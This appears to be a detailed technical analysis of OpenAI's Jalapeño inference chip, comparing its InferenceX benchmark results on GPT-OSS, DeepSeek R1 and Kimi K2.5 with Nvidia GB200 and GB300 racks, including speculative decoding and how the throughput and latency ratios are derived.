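The charts in OpenAI's appendix show the model, scenario and power ratings, and for R1 and Kimi the number format. They don't show the layout or the number of simultaneous requests behind each headline figure, which someone repeating a run would need first. Those settings are also relevant to the claim by Shan and colleagues that Jalapeño wins without tuning for any particular point on the curve. An operator still has to change layouts to cover the whole GPT-OSS curve, as with Nvidia's systems.

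### One pool of chips or two

OpenAI's argument for a shared pool is that traffic changes. Suppose a hypothetical system has 12 chips, and each request needs 8 chip-seconds of prefill and 4 of decode. With eight chips assigned to prefill and four to decode, the system completes one request per second and every chip is busy. If each request instead needs 4 chip-seconds of prefill and 8 of decode, the four decode chips can finish only one request every two seconds, and three-quarters of the prefill capacity sits idle. A shared pool of 12 chips would still complete one request per second.

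According to ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips talk, OpenAI said that an idle accelerator still draws baseline power for its package, memory, and connections. Jalapeño switches off the blocks that a given phase doesn't need. OpenAI counts three phases because it plans to add a small draft model, and Shan and colleagues agree that this model should sit close to the large one. Drafting saves time only if the two models can exchange tokens very quickly.

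Shan and colleagues note that moving the KV cache can sometimes keep the hardware busier, though it takes some extra power and time per request. When demand is steady, separate pools particularly suit ordinary GPUs, which need big batches of one kind of work to run efficiently.

In the steady 8k/1k scenario, the choice between shared and separate pools hardly matters with a single user, since no other prompt interrupts the answer. Under heavy load, a shared pool could reduce Jalapeño's throughput, and its lead over Nvidia is smaller at peak throughput than in time between tokens. The shared pool could explain that difference, but so could Jalapeño's main strength being short delays. Running Jalapeño with separate pools would show whether the shared pool is responsible, but OpenAI has little reason to do that.

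### Writing the kernels

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication or a step of attention. OpenAI acknowledges that each new model family needs new kernels and its own optimisations. None of the three open-weight models was in Jalapeño's original production plan. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to bring them to high performance within two months.

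Shan and colleagues describe the kernels as close to assembly language, the lowest level at which people normally program a processor, with some about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI tests them with correctness checks and a custom tool for catching errors. Engineers guided the early work closely, then left more of the work to an internal version of Codex. DeepSeek R1 was the clearest example of this. OpenAI had no MLA kernels until it decided to run the model on InferenceX, and Codex wrote efficient ones without help from the kernel engineers.

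The chip needs this effort because of how it fetches data. On most AI accelerators, software moves data into a small working memory beside each core. Jalapeño instead has an ordinary cache and is designed to fetch data before the core needs it. Shan and colleagues consider this faster in principle but harder to predict, so someone has to find a good fetching pattern for each size and shape of calculation. An AI system can try many patterns. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels ran selected attention and expert blocks of GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than kernels written by its human experts. It adds that this gain doesn't apply to the whole model.

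Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some levels of interactivity in less than two weeks, and OpenAI went from TP8 to TP32 within eight days. Gains that large suggest the software was far from finished, so the August results may well understate what the chip can do.

They also make the results hard to generalise. OpenAI knew the models, the prompt lengths and the answer lengths in advance, and it wrote new software to run them. Nvidia's engineers tune for the same scenario, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a buyer of computing power wants to know how well a chip runs a new model in the first week after release, and results from three models after two months of work don't show that. Shan and colleagues are optimistic because the work went so fast. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency* (2026) is less optimistic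 and calls the maturity of the software a weak point. Both views fit the evidence. OpenAI can evidently write good kernels quickly for a target it has chosen, but the chip's performance on the many workloads OpenAI hasn't tuned for remains unmeasured.

Some of the speed may also come from a technique that isn't specific to Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI's internal "gigakernel", a single program that loops on the chip and avoids returning to the host computer between operations. TileRT, the program that sped up GLM-5 on Nvidia's GPUs, does something similar. Shan and colleagues don't specify whether the benchmark runs used the gigakernel. If the runs did, part of Jalapeño's lead in latency comes from a programming technique that Nvidia's systems could use too.

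### What SemiAnalysis checked

Shan and colleagues write that they ran InferenceX in the lab with OpenAI's engineers. They specify in their caveats that OpenAI provided all the numbers and that they verified the InferenceX runs in person. The main claims differ considerably in how much outside support they have.

| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Speed and throughput on the three models | OpenAI supplied the figures; SemiAnalysis verified runs in the lab |
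| Accuracy on the three models | SemiAnalysis confirmed GSM8K scores on par with Nvidia's chips |
| Performance across the full InferenceX suite | Nobody outside OpenAI; SemiAnalysis did not run it |
| Performance on AgentX | Nobody; SemiAnalysis had seen no results |
| A wider lead on OpenAI's own frontier models | OpenAI alone, from internal tests |
| Faster AI-written kernels | OpenAI alone |

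SemiAnalysis's visit makes the results considerably more credible. OpenAI has a simulator, "chilisim", that predicts measured performance to within 5 per cent, so it could have produced plausible curves without a working system. During the visit, SemiAnalysis saw physical chips run the models at speeds similar to those reported. Its staff maintain the benchmark, so they were well placed to notice an altered client or shortened answers.

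A visit is weaker evidence than an independent test. The caveats don't specify which points on the curves the visitors saw, or who controlled the machine that sent the requests and kept the time. Results were also changing from week to week, and Shan and colleagues mention receiving a series of archive files from the Jalapeño team. For any points measured after the visit, readers would have only OpenAI's word. None of this suggests that the numbers are wrong. A reader can be confident that Jalapeño runs these models very fast, but should be less sure of the exact height of each curve.

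OpenAI had just written its first MLA kernels, so the accuracy check was needed to rule out gross faults, but it has similar limits. Doubleword's *Model Evals* lists 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set and reports a score of 96.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For a model at that level, two runs of the full set could differ by about 1.3 percentage points by chance alone, yet a true drop of that size would mean over 40 per cent more wrong answers. Comparing the two systems question by question would narrow the uncertainty, but a result described as "on par" can still include a real loss of accuracy.

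The questions are also short, so the test could miss a fault in the attention kernels that appears only after several thousand tokens, even though the speed test uses prompts of around 7,000. Such faults are plausible in kernels only weeks old. AWS's *Dataset Evaluation Design*, the documentation for Amazon's own AI chips, calls tests like GSM8K the "coarsest, cheapest signal" of accuracy. When a model fails such a test there, engineers compare individual prompts and then individual parts of the model. These comparisons would be a better check on Jalapeño even after a pass. OpenAI could run R1 on both chips with identical long prompts and publish how far the predicted probabilities for each token differ.

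Outsiders cannot make such checks, because they would need Teacup, the kernels, and a Jalapeño chip, which OpenAI doesn't plan to sell. Once Jalapeño is in service, customers will be able to time its answers, but they won't know how many users share the chips or how much power the chips draw.

### Are the models too old?

Shan and colleagues object that none of the three is at the frontier of open models. R1 came out in January 2025, 19 months before the talk. Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results for larger and newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). New and large models are harder to get running on a new chip, so leaving them out made OpenAI's work somewhat easier.

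The time needed to write kernels for a new architecture was a more likely obstacle than memory. Memory was probably sufficient, since Kimi K3's weights would take about 1.5 terabytes at four bits and a tray of eight Jalapeño chips holds nearly 1.9.

OpenAI answers that it didn't design any of the three models together with the chip. This is persuasive for R1 and Kimi, because other companies made them and OpenAI had to write new attention kernels before it could run them. It is less persuasive for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own model. OpenAI released it in MXFP4, and Jalapeño's matrix units work directly in that family of formats. That match could help Jalapeño in this test even if OpenAI didn't plan it.

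The age of the models also helps Nvidia in one respect. Engineers have been tuning R1 for its GPUs since early 2025, so Jalapeño was compared with a baseline that had received far more work than one for a model released last month. Kimi K2.5 is not obsolete. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™, Open Source Continuous Inference Standard and Research Platform* notes that the later Kimi K2.7-Code has the same architecture, and Shan and colleagues note that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on K2.5.

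The objection therefore only slightly weakens the results on the three models, but it limits what can be predicted from them. OpenAI says that Jalapeño's advantage grew on its own frontier models, which would be the best reply, but it has published no figures that others could check. The closest thing to outside evidence is a demonstration that Shan and colleagues describe, in which an internal coding model ran at 1.2 milliseconds per token, with no Nvidia system for comparison.

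### Since August

By late November 2026, a SemiAnalysis page listed Jalapeño among the chips that InferenceX covers and Teacup among its serving programs. The page also lists newer models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But it lists chips and models separately, so it doesn't show that Jalapeño has run any of the newer models or that anyone has tested B0.

Readers can check for Jalapeño results on the dashboard, which they can filter by chip, model and date. An AgentX run would be the most informative addition, followed by a B0 run of the same three models, which would directly test the 25 per cent forecast. Other InferenceX results link to a public run with logs, and opening a Jalapeño point would show whether it does too. GitHub keeps those logs for only 90 days, so any dating from the Hot Chips talk would have expired on 23 November, though the results remain in SemiAnalysis's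 database.

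## Choosing the Nvidia baseline: GB200, GB300 and multi-token prediction

OpenAI almost certainly took the Nvidia results in its ratios from InferenceX's public data rather than running the systems itself. For its main comparison, it left out runs that used multi-token prediction (MTP), which lets a system produce several tokens in one pass of the large model. This choice affected the ratios more than any other. OpenAI included MTP runs in one separate test, which Jalapeño also won, but by a smaller margin.

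### The GB200 and GB300 racks

The two Nvidia systems, GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, each connect 72 GPUs over NVLink, which lets an operator spread a model's experts over many of them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* describes decode layouts for DeepSeek R1 that use 32 GPUs on such a rack, compared with eight in a B200 server. Spreading the experts helps because each GPU holds fewer of them, so it has fewer weights to read, and each expert receives more tokens. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a GPU holds 32 of R1's 256 experts in an eight-GPU server but four in a group of 64.

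GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as GB200 but 50% more memory and about 50% higher peak four-bit arithmetic throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) adds that GB300 doubles the speed of certain instructions that attention uses heavily. All three chips in the table can multiply four-bit numbers directly. The arithmetic rates come from the chips' makers, and Nvidia's exclude the higher figures it quotes for matrices with many zeros.

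| Per chip | GB200 | GB300 | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM3E | 232 GB HBM4 (216 GiB) |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 15.4 TB/s |
| Peak four-bit operations per second | about 10 quadrillion | about 15 quadrillion | 13.4 quadrillion |
| Operations per byte needed to keep the arithmetic units busy | about 1,250 | about 1,900 | about 870 |
| Chips on the fastest network | 72 | 72 | 128 |

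Jalapeño has 1.9 times the bandwidth of GB300 and slightly less arithmetic throughput at half the rated power, which gives it about 1.8 times the arithmetic throughput per rated watt. Prefill dominates a heavily loaded 8k/1k run and depends on arithmetic, so the specifications roughly account for Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times in peak work per watt. Bandwidth accounts for only part of its latency lead, since GB300's latency is 3.4 to 3.6 times Jalapeño's. Shorter fixed delays in each layer probably explain much of the rest.

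The 8k/1k scenario makes little use of GB300's extra memory on these models. On R1, SemiAnalysis reports that GB300 processed 9 per cent more tokens per GPU than GB200 at 93 tokens per second per user, 29 per cent more at 162 and 5 per cent more at 231. On Kimi, it led by 5 to 11 per cent at the three speeds in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72*. The gap is wider when memory is scarce. LMSYS found that GB300 had 1.53 times GB200's throughput on R1 with 128,000-token prompts. On the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, still in 8k/1k, SemiAnalysis found that GB300 had up to 2.83 times GB200's throughput, because it could use a layout that did not fit in GB200's memory.

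### Where the baseline numbers came from

ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI showed a slide comparing Jalapeño with the July 2026 Pareto frontier of other accelerators. The slide described InferenceX as a source of public comparisons. Neither OpenAI's statement nor SemiAnalysis's article mentions OpenAI running Nvidia hardware for the test.

The figures support the same conclusion. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI gives GB200 a peak of 44,960 tokens per second per kilowatt, which is 53,952 tokens per second per GPU at the chip's 1.2-kilowatt rating. SemiAnalysis publishes 52,037 tokens per second per GPU for GB200 at 78 tokens per second per user and 49,784 at 87. A straight line through those two points would reach about 54,500 at 68 tokens per second per user, the lowest speed in SemiAnalysis's comparison with AMD's MI355X. OpenAI's peak is just below that. For Kimi, OpenAI's fastest GB300 result is 182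 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis's published range for the two racks ends at 180.

The table brings together the details of each baseline. The last two rows come from OpenAI's figures, with the power rating multiplied back in.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Serving software | Dynamo with TensorRT-LLM | probably Dynamo with TensorRT-LLM | probably Dynamo with vLLM |
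| Date of runs | 7 January 2026 | probably February to July 2026 | by July 2026 |
| Peak tokens per second per GPU | 53,952 | 16,493 | 16,607 |
| Fastest tokens per second per user | 535.28 | 169.41 | 182.46 |

Dynamo is Nvidia's program for coordinating groups of servers, including those that split prefill from decode. The GPT-OSS entries come from SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on GB200 NVL72*, which lists 34 configurations, including disaggregated ones that span several servers. The R1 software is inferred from *The State of Scaling LLM Inference*, which discusses GB300 results on Dynamo and TensorRT-LLM in February 2026. The Kimi software comes from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, a ranking at 50 tokens per second per user. Its newest result is from 7 August, after OpenAI's cut-off.

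The closest published description of a Kimi layout is for GB200, in an April 2026 SemiAnalysis article. The setup used vLLM without speculative decoding, with four GPUs for prefill and eight to sixteen for decode. GB200 reached its peak with 2,048 to 4,096 requests in progress, when each user received 23 to 36 tokens per second. The weights were in NVFP4, although OpenAI labels its Kimi chart MXFP4. If the GB300 runs also used NVFP4, Jalapeño and GB300 ran slightly different versions of the model, and GB300 would have had about 6 per cent more weight data to read, because NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

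The fastest Nvidia points use far less than a full rack for each user. For R1, an average request has about 8,290 tokens, counting prompt and answer, and takes 5.99 seconds on GB300, so serving one request at a time would process 1,384 tokens per second. OpenAI's figures put GB300 at about 165 tokens per second per GPU at that speed, which implies 8.4 GPUs for each request in progress. The same calculation gives about nine for the other two models. It doesn't determine the total number of GPUs, because 36 GPUs serving four requests would give the same result as nine serving one. But Shan and colleagues say the GB200 point for GPT-OSS had a concurrency of 1, so that run probably used about nine GPUs.

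The "July 2026" date given by ServeTheHome is apparently when OpenAI took the data, and some of the runs were older. SemiAnalysis's only GPT-OSS runs on GB200 were on 7 January, more than seven months before the talk. Software updates can raise throughput substantially in that time. In an extreme case, PyTorch reports that GB300's throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 50 tokens per second per user rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU between April and June 2026. Part of that gain came from MTP, and the model was new. GPT-OSS was already five months old in January, so a rerun would probably gain much less. Still, the 1.9-fold lead on GPT-OSS rests on the oldest Nvidia data of the three.

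The public summaries can also conflict. In its Kimi K2.6 ranking, SemiAnalysis gives GB300 5,601 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second per user. On its comparison page for the two racks, it gives 9,986 at 64 tokens per second per user. Throughput per GPU usually falls as speed per user rises, so the two figures must come from different sets of runs. OpenAI's peak of 16,607 fits the higher curve better.

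An auditor should therefore check the individual results. Muxup, a technical blog, has published a set of InferenceX result files from December 2025, and each entry records the software, the number of GPUs, the concurrency and whether MTP was on. To check the R1 baseline, a reader can select GB300 runs up to the end of July that used 8k/1k and FP4 without MTP. The fastest run should show 169.41 tokens per second per user, and the highest throughput should be about 16,493 tokens per second per GPU. A match to two decimal places would leave little doubt about the baseline's source.

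### Why GPT-OSS has no GB300 result

TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that OpenAI published no GB300 figure for GPT-OSS. The omission looks suspicious because GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own model, gives the highest work-per-watt ratio.

The most likely explanation is that InferenceX had no such result. SemiAnalysis added GB300 to the benchmark in February 2026, a month after the only GB200 runs of GPT-OSS, and had by then begun moving on to newer models. GB300 is also missing from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, a ranking whose newest result dates from 5 June. That is weak evidence, because the ranking covers only systems measured at 50 tokens per second per user and also omits GB200, which SemiAnalysis did test.

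GB300 can run GPT-OSS. Lambda, a cloud company, submitted a result for the model on four GB300 GPUs to MLPerf, a separate industry benchmark, and reported up to 29 per cent more throughput per GPU than on a B200 server. OpenAI could not have put that result on its chart, because the MLPerf test uses different requests, but it could have rented a GB300 system and run InferenceX on it.

Using GB200 instead of GB300 probably made little difference to the ratio. GB300's power rating is 17 per cent higher, so it must process 17 per cent more tokens per GPU to match GB200 per rated watt. On R1 it did so at only one of the three speeds SemiAnalysis compared. Jalapeño's 1.9-fold lead would fall to about 1.7 if GB300 processed 29 per cent more tokens per GPU than GB200 on GPT-OSS, and rise to about 2.0 if it processed 9 per cent more. The age of the GB200 data is a bigger concern than the choice of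 chip.

### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding needs fewer passes through the large model than single-token prediction (STP) because a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens. In the strict sense of multi-token prediction (MTP), extra prediction layers built into the large model produce the drafts, but OpenAI also uses the term for a separate draft model. DeepSeek released R1 with a built-in prediction layer, while GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 came without one, which is probably why OpenAI called R1 a good case for drafting.

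OpenAI's example at Hot Chips had seven drafts:

1. The draft model guesses seven tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all seven guesses in a single pass and computes its own choice at each position.
3. The system accepts the guesses in order until one fails the check. It discards that guess and everything after it.
4. The large model's own token takes the place of the failed guess. If all seven pass, the large model supplies an eighth token.

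Each pass therefore produces between one and eight tokens. The large model can check the guesses in parallel because they are all available before the pass starts, like the tokens of a prompt. A correct implementation preserves the quality of the answers, since the large model either accepts each guess or generates the token itself.

The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each draft has the same chance *a* of passing once the ones before it have passed, then with seven drafts

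average tokens per pass = (1 − a⁸) ÷ (1 − a)

The last column below assumes that drafting and checking together make each round 20 per cent longer than an ordinary pass.

| Chance that a draft passes | Tokens per pass | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7× |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.0× |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.6× |
| 80% | 4.2 | 3.5× |
| 90% | 5.7 | 4.7× |
| 100% | 8.0 | 6.7× |

Later draft tokens add much less than early ones because one wrong guess discards every token after it. If each guess has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the seventh draft token is kept only 8 per cent of the time. NVIDIA's benchmark recipe for Kimi K2.6 simulates an average of 2.49 tokens per pass, far below the maximum of eight in OpenAI's example.

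The prompts also affect MTP performance, because predictable text is easier to draft. InferenceX's random tokens make the next token hard to guess. SemiAnalysis changed its DeepSeek V4 tests to specify chat-formatted prompts for MTP runs because draft models do worse on random ones. If it followed this rule for R1, the MTP and STP runs used different kinds of prompt.

Speculative decoding helps most when the system has few users, because the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle and checking eight tokens takes little longer than computing one. Under heavy load the units are already busy, so every rejected draft takes time from other users' tokens. The benefit is also limited in 8k/1k because drafting doesn't speed up prefill.

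### Did the Nvidia baselines use MTP?

OpenAI marks every chart in its appendix "STP" (single-token prediction), and the evidence supports those labels. ServeTheHome, however, writes that Jalapeño used STP while the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction (MTP). If that applied to every comparison, OpenAI's published ratios would understate Jalapeño's lead.

ServeTheHome's report describes a separate pair of slides on which OpenAI compared single-token Jalapeño with GB300 using multi-token prediction (MTP) on R1, and says Jalapeño's margin was smaller there than in the plain GB300 comparison. This suggests that the plain comparison did not use MTP, since otherwise there would have been no reason for a separate test or a smaller margin.

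SemiAnalysis's public R1 curve for GB300 is so much higher than OpenAI's baseline that it almost certainly includes MTP runs, which OpenAI must have filtered out. At the baseline's fastest point, 169 tokens per second per user, GB300 processes about 165 tokens per second per GPU. In SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X*, it processes 4,744 tokens per second per GPU at 167 tokens per second per user, and the curve continues to at least 312 per user. For Kimi, the public curve ends almost where OpenAI's baseline does, which suggests that there were no faster MTP runs to leave out.

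ServeTheHome wrote its report live during the talk. Its sentence appears beside the slide explaining speculative decoding and probably refers to the separate R1 test. SemiAnalysis's main chart may add to the confusion because it compares Jalapeño's STP results with each rival's best configuration, "all with MTP". Shan and colleagues call STP against STP the more like-for-like comparison.

### Jalapeño without MTP against GB300 with it

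In the separate R1 test, Jalapeño had about 1.5 times the peak throughput per kilowatt of GB300 with MTP, and GB300's end-to-end latency was about 2.2 times as long. When both systems use STP, the ratios are 1.7 and 3.6. MTP therefore raised GB300's peak throughput by only about a tenth, but made it roughly 1.6 times as fast at completing a single request.

The public data roughly reproduces the latency result. At 312 tokens per second per user, an average 920-token answer takes about 2.9 seconds. Adding just under 0.6 seconds for the first token, as in the STP run, gives 3.5 seconds. This is 2.1 times Jalapeño's 1.65 seconds, close to OpenAI's figure of 2.2.

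MTP makes a much larger difference to the most dramatic result in OpenAI's appendix, which is that Jalapeño delivers 104.3 times more throughput per kilowatt on R1 at the fastest speed GB300 reached with STP. At that speed, the end of its STP curve, GB300 can serve very few users at once. With MTP it can serve a large batch at nearly the same speed, and the public figure of 4,744 tokens per second per GPU works out to about 3,390 per kilowatt. Jalapeño's 12,258 per kilowatt is only about 3.6 times as much. The public curve may include runs from after July, but they could hardly account for a change from 104 to under four. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference* shows a similar effect on cost, with MTP reducing the price of a million tokens on GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11.

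Whether STP or MTP is the right baseline depends on what a reader wants to know. Someone comparing the chips and their low-level software should use STP on both sides, so that the quality of the draft model does not affect the result. Someone deciding what to run today should compare against Nvidia's best configuration, which uses MTP, because operators commonly run it that way. Against that baseline, Jalapeño's lead on R1 is about 1.5 times in peak work per watt and 2.2 times in latency. An operator choosing between finished systems would want results with MTP on both, which OpenAI has not published.

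OpenAI also ran the MTP comparison on only one model. As a rough estimate for Kimi, if GB300 gained the full 2.49 tokens per pass from NVIDIA's K2.6 recipe and drafting took no time, its fastest speed would rise from 182 to about 454 tokens per second per user, still below the 694 that Jalapeño reached with STP. On GPT-OSS, GB200 would need a net gain of about 2.7 times to catch up, which requires a pass rate above 70 per cent under the assumptions in the table. Jalapeño would probably still be faster on both models, but by a much smaller margin on GPT-OSS.

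### Would MTP make Jalapeño three to five times faster?

OpenAI projected at Hot Chips that MTP would cut Jalapeño's latency by a further factor of three to five at the same energy per token. Shan and colleagues also expect a large benefit. They say speculative decoding usually cuts cost per token by a factor of three to five, but this is a general estimate, not a measurement of Jalapeño.

The projection is possible but optimistic. Jalapeño takes about 23 microseconds per layer on R1, so running a one-layer draft model seven times would take about 0.16 milliseconds. Checking eight tokens at once would also use more experts, about 22 per cent instead of 3 per cent if the tokens choose independently. On 32 chips, reading those extra weights would add about 0.14 milliseconds. A round would therefore take about a fifth longer than Jalapeño's 1.43-millisecond pass, as in the table above. A threefold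 gain would then require about 75 per cent of drafts to be accepted, and a fivefold gain about 92 per cent. On eight chips, the extra reading would take four times as long, and a threefold gain would require about 83 per cent.

On GB300, MTP raised the fastest public R1 speed by a factor of about 1.8, from 169 to at least 312 tokens per second per user. Jalapeño might gain more, because its short delays mean each draft turn takes little time and OpenAI can train a draft model to suit its own models. But it would be a mistake to multiply the published lead by three or five, particularly where the Nvidia results don't use MTP either.

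## Computing the four published figures for each model

OpenAI summarizes each model's two curves with four comparisons. The headline ratios range from 1.5 to 1.9 for peak throughput and from 1.7 to 3.6 for end-to-end latency. The much larger ratios, up to 104, compare the systems at the highest speed per user that the Nvidia system reached.

The table lists all twelve comparisons from the appendix to OpenAI's statement. The Nvidia system is GB200 for GPT-OSS and GB300 for the other two models. Throughput is in "mixed" tokens per second per kilowatt of rated chip power.

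| Figure | Model | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |
| End-to-end latency | GPT-OSS 120B | 1.03 s | 1.80 s | 1.7 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 1.65 s | 5.99 s | 3.6 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 1.56 s | 5.31 s | 3.4 |
| Minimum TBT | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.69 ms | 1.87 ms | 2.7 |
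| | DeepSeek R1 | 1.43 ms | 5.90 ms | 4.1 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 1.44 ms | 5.48 ms | 3.8 |
| Throughput at Nvidia's minimum TBT | GPT-OSS 120B | 22,935 | 427 | 53.7 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 12,258 | 118 | 104.3 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 6,744 | 120 | 56.1 |

The ratios match those calculated from the raw values, apart from small rounding differences. For example, 12,258 divided by 118 is 103.9, which differs slightly from the published ratio, so the unrounded figure for GB300 was probably about 117.5.

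### Which point on the curve each figure uses

Every point on a system's curve pairs a speed per user with a throughput, which OpenAI calculates as

throughput per kilowatt = (input tokens + output tokens) ÷ (seconds × number of chips × rated kilowatts per chip)

The four ratios are then:

- **Peak throughput:** Jalapeño's highest throughput per kilowatt ÷ Nvidia's highest. Both values come from the heavily loaded end of the curve.
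- **End-to-end latency:** Nvidia's latency ÷ Jalapeño's. OpenAI doesn't specify the point, but the times are so short that they are presumably the lowest each system achieved.
- **Minimum TBT:** Nvidia's shortest time between tokens ÷ Jalapeño's. Both come from the fastest point on the curve.
- **Throughput at Nvidia's minimum TBT:** Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt at Nvidia's highest speed per user ÷ Nvidia's throughput per kilowatt at that speed.

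Only the last figure compares systems "at a matched user experience", which is how OpenAI describes its method. Each system reaches its peak throughput at its own speed per user, and OpenAI doesn't publish those speeds. A system can raise its peak throughput by serving each user more slowly. SemiAnalysis avoids this problem in its own rankings by comparing all chips at 50 tokens per second per user.

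This objection doesn't undermine the peak ratio for GPT-OSS. Shan and colleagues report that, at the speed per user where GB200 reaches its highest throughput, Jalapeño has nearly double GB200's throughput per megawatt. They don't confirm this for R1 or Kimi. If Jalapeño's peak on those models came at a lower speed per user than GB300's, a comparison at matched speeds would show a smaller lead than the published ratios. Otherwise, the published ratios stand.

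OpenAI doesn't specify how it calculated Jalapeño's throughput at the matched speed of 535.28 tokens per second per user. Jalapeño very probably had no run at exactly that speed, so OpenAI must have either interpolated between two runs or used the nearest faster one. Using the faster run would slightly understate Jalapeño's throughput.

### What "mixed" tokens count

OpenAI doesn't define "mixed", but the label must mean input plus output tokens. In the public results for GB200 on GPT-OSS, SemiAnalysis reports 8,905 tokens per second per chip at 330 tokens per second per user, with about 17 requests in progress. Seventeen users at that speed receive about 5,600 tokens per second from the whole system, so a single chip can't be generating 8,905, and the count has to include prompt tokens. OpenAI's peak for GB200 fits the same public curve, so it uses the same count.

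An average request in this scenario has about 7,370 prompt tokens and 920 answer tokens, so about eight of every nine tokens counted are prompt tokens. Of Jalapeño's 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt on GPT-OSS, about 76,000 are prompt tokens and 9,500 are answer tokens. On R1, Jalapeño generates roughly 2,180 answer tokens per second per kilowatt at its peak, and GB300 generates about 1,310.

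Counting only output tokens would leave the ratios unchanged if both systems handled requests of the same average lengths. But the peak ratios mostly measure how efficiently each system processes prompts. With short prompts and long answers, decode would dominate and the ratios could be quite different. InferenceX has such a scenario, with nominal lengths of 1,000 tokens for prompts and 8,000 for answers, but OpenAI published no results for it.

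Readers who want output tokens alone have to be careful with the InferenceX dashboard. When a system runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, Patel and colleagues divide its output by the number of decode GPUs, leaving out the prefill GPUs. Suppose a system has eight GPUs for prefill and four for decode, and completes ten average requests per second:

| Count | Calculation | Tokens per second per GPU |
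|---|---|---|
| Input and output, all GPUs | 82,900 ÷ 12 | 6,908 |
| Output only, all GPUs | 9,200 ÷ 12 | 767 |
| Output only, decode GPUs | 9,200 ÷ 4 | 2,300 |

Jalapeño has no separate decode pool, so its output has to be divided by all its chips. Comparing that figure with the 2,300 in the last row would make the Nvidia system look three times as productive as it is. The distortion is smaller at the fast end of the curve, where most GPUs do decode. SemiAnalysis attaches similar warnings to its figures for input throughput, cost, power and energy per token. OpenAI's mixed count avoids the problem, which is a good reason to use it even though it makes the absolute numbers look large.

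### The ratios of 53.7, 104.3 and 56.1

OpenAI's largest ratios compare throughput per kilowatt at the highest speed per user that Nvidia's systems reached. On GPT-OSS, GB200 reached its top speed of 535 tokens per second while serving one person. It processed 427 tokens per second per kilowatt, less than 1 per cent of its peak throughput per kilowatt. At the same speed per user, Jalapeño could still serve many people at once, and it processed 22,935 tokens per second per kilowatt, 53.7 times as many as GB200.

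The result changes greatly at lower speeds. The next table uses three other points from SemiAnalysis's public GB200 curve, divided by the chip's 1.2-kilowatt rating. OpenAI doesn't publish Jalapeño's throughput at these speeds as numbers, but it must be between 22,935, its throughput at the higher speed of 535, and its peak of 85,448. These limits give a range for the ratio.

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Requests in progress on GB200 | GB200 tokens/s per kW | Jalapeño's throughput ÷ GB200's |
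|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | about 343 | 27,945 | 0.8 to 3.1 |
| 243 | about 56 | 16,271 | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| 330 | about 17 | 7,421 | 3.1 to 11.5 |
| 535 | 1 | 427 | 53.7 |

Between the last two rows, GB200's speed per user rises by 62 per cent while its throughput falls by a factor of 17. If SemiAnalysis had not tested GB200 at a concurrency of 1, the system's curve would have ended at 330 and the published ratio would have been at most 11.5. The extra run showed that GB200 could serve a user faster, yet it made GB200 look far worse against Jalapeño. The ratio is a poor summary of the distance between the two curves because it can move against a system when that system's results improve.

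The end of the curve is equally steep for R1. *Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results*, by the GitHub user asb, converts December 2025 results to energy per request. With eight users, a 20-GPU GB200 set-up gave each user 127.7 tokens per second and used 13.0 watt-hours per request. With four users, it gave each 132.0 tokens per second and used 24.7 watt-hours, so a 3 per cent gain in speed almost doubled the energy. Stopping a benchmark at eight users rather than four could therefore change a ratio like OpenAI's by nearly a factor of two.

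All three Nvidia baselines fall to about 1 per cent of their peak throughput at their fastest points. OpenAI's three ratios differ mostly because Jalapeño maintains a different share of its own peak throughput at those speeds.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's top speed (tokens/s per user) | 535 | 169 | 182 |
| The same speed as a share of Jalapeño's top speed | 37% | 24% | 26% |
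| Share of peak throughput that Nvidia keeps there | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of peak throughput that Jalapeño keeps there | 27% | 62% | 37% |

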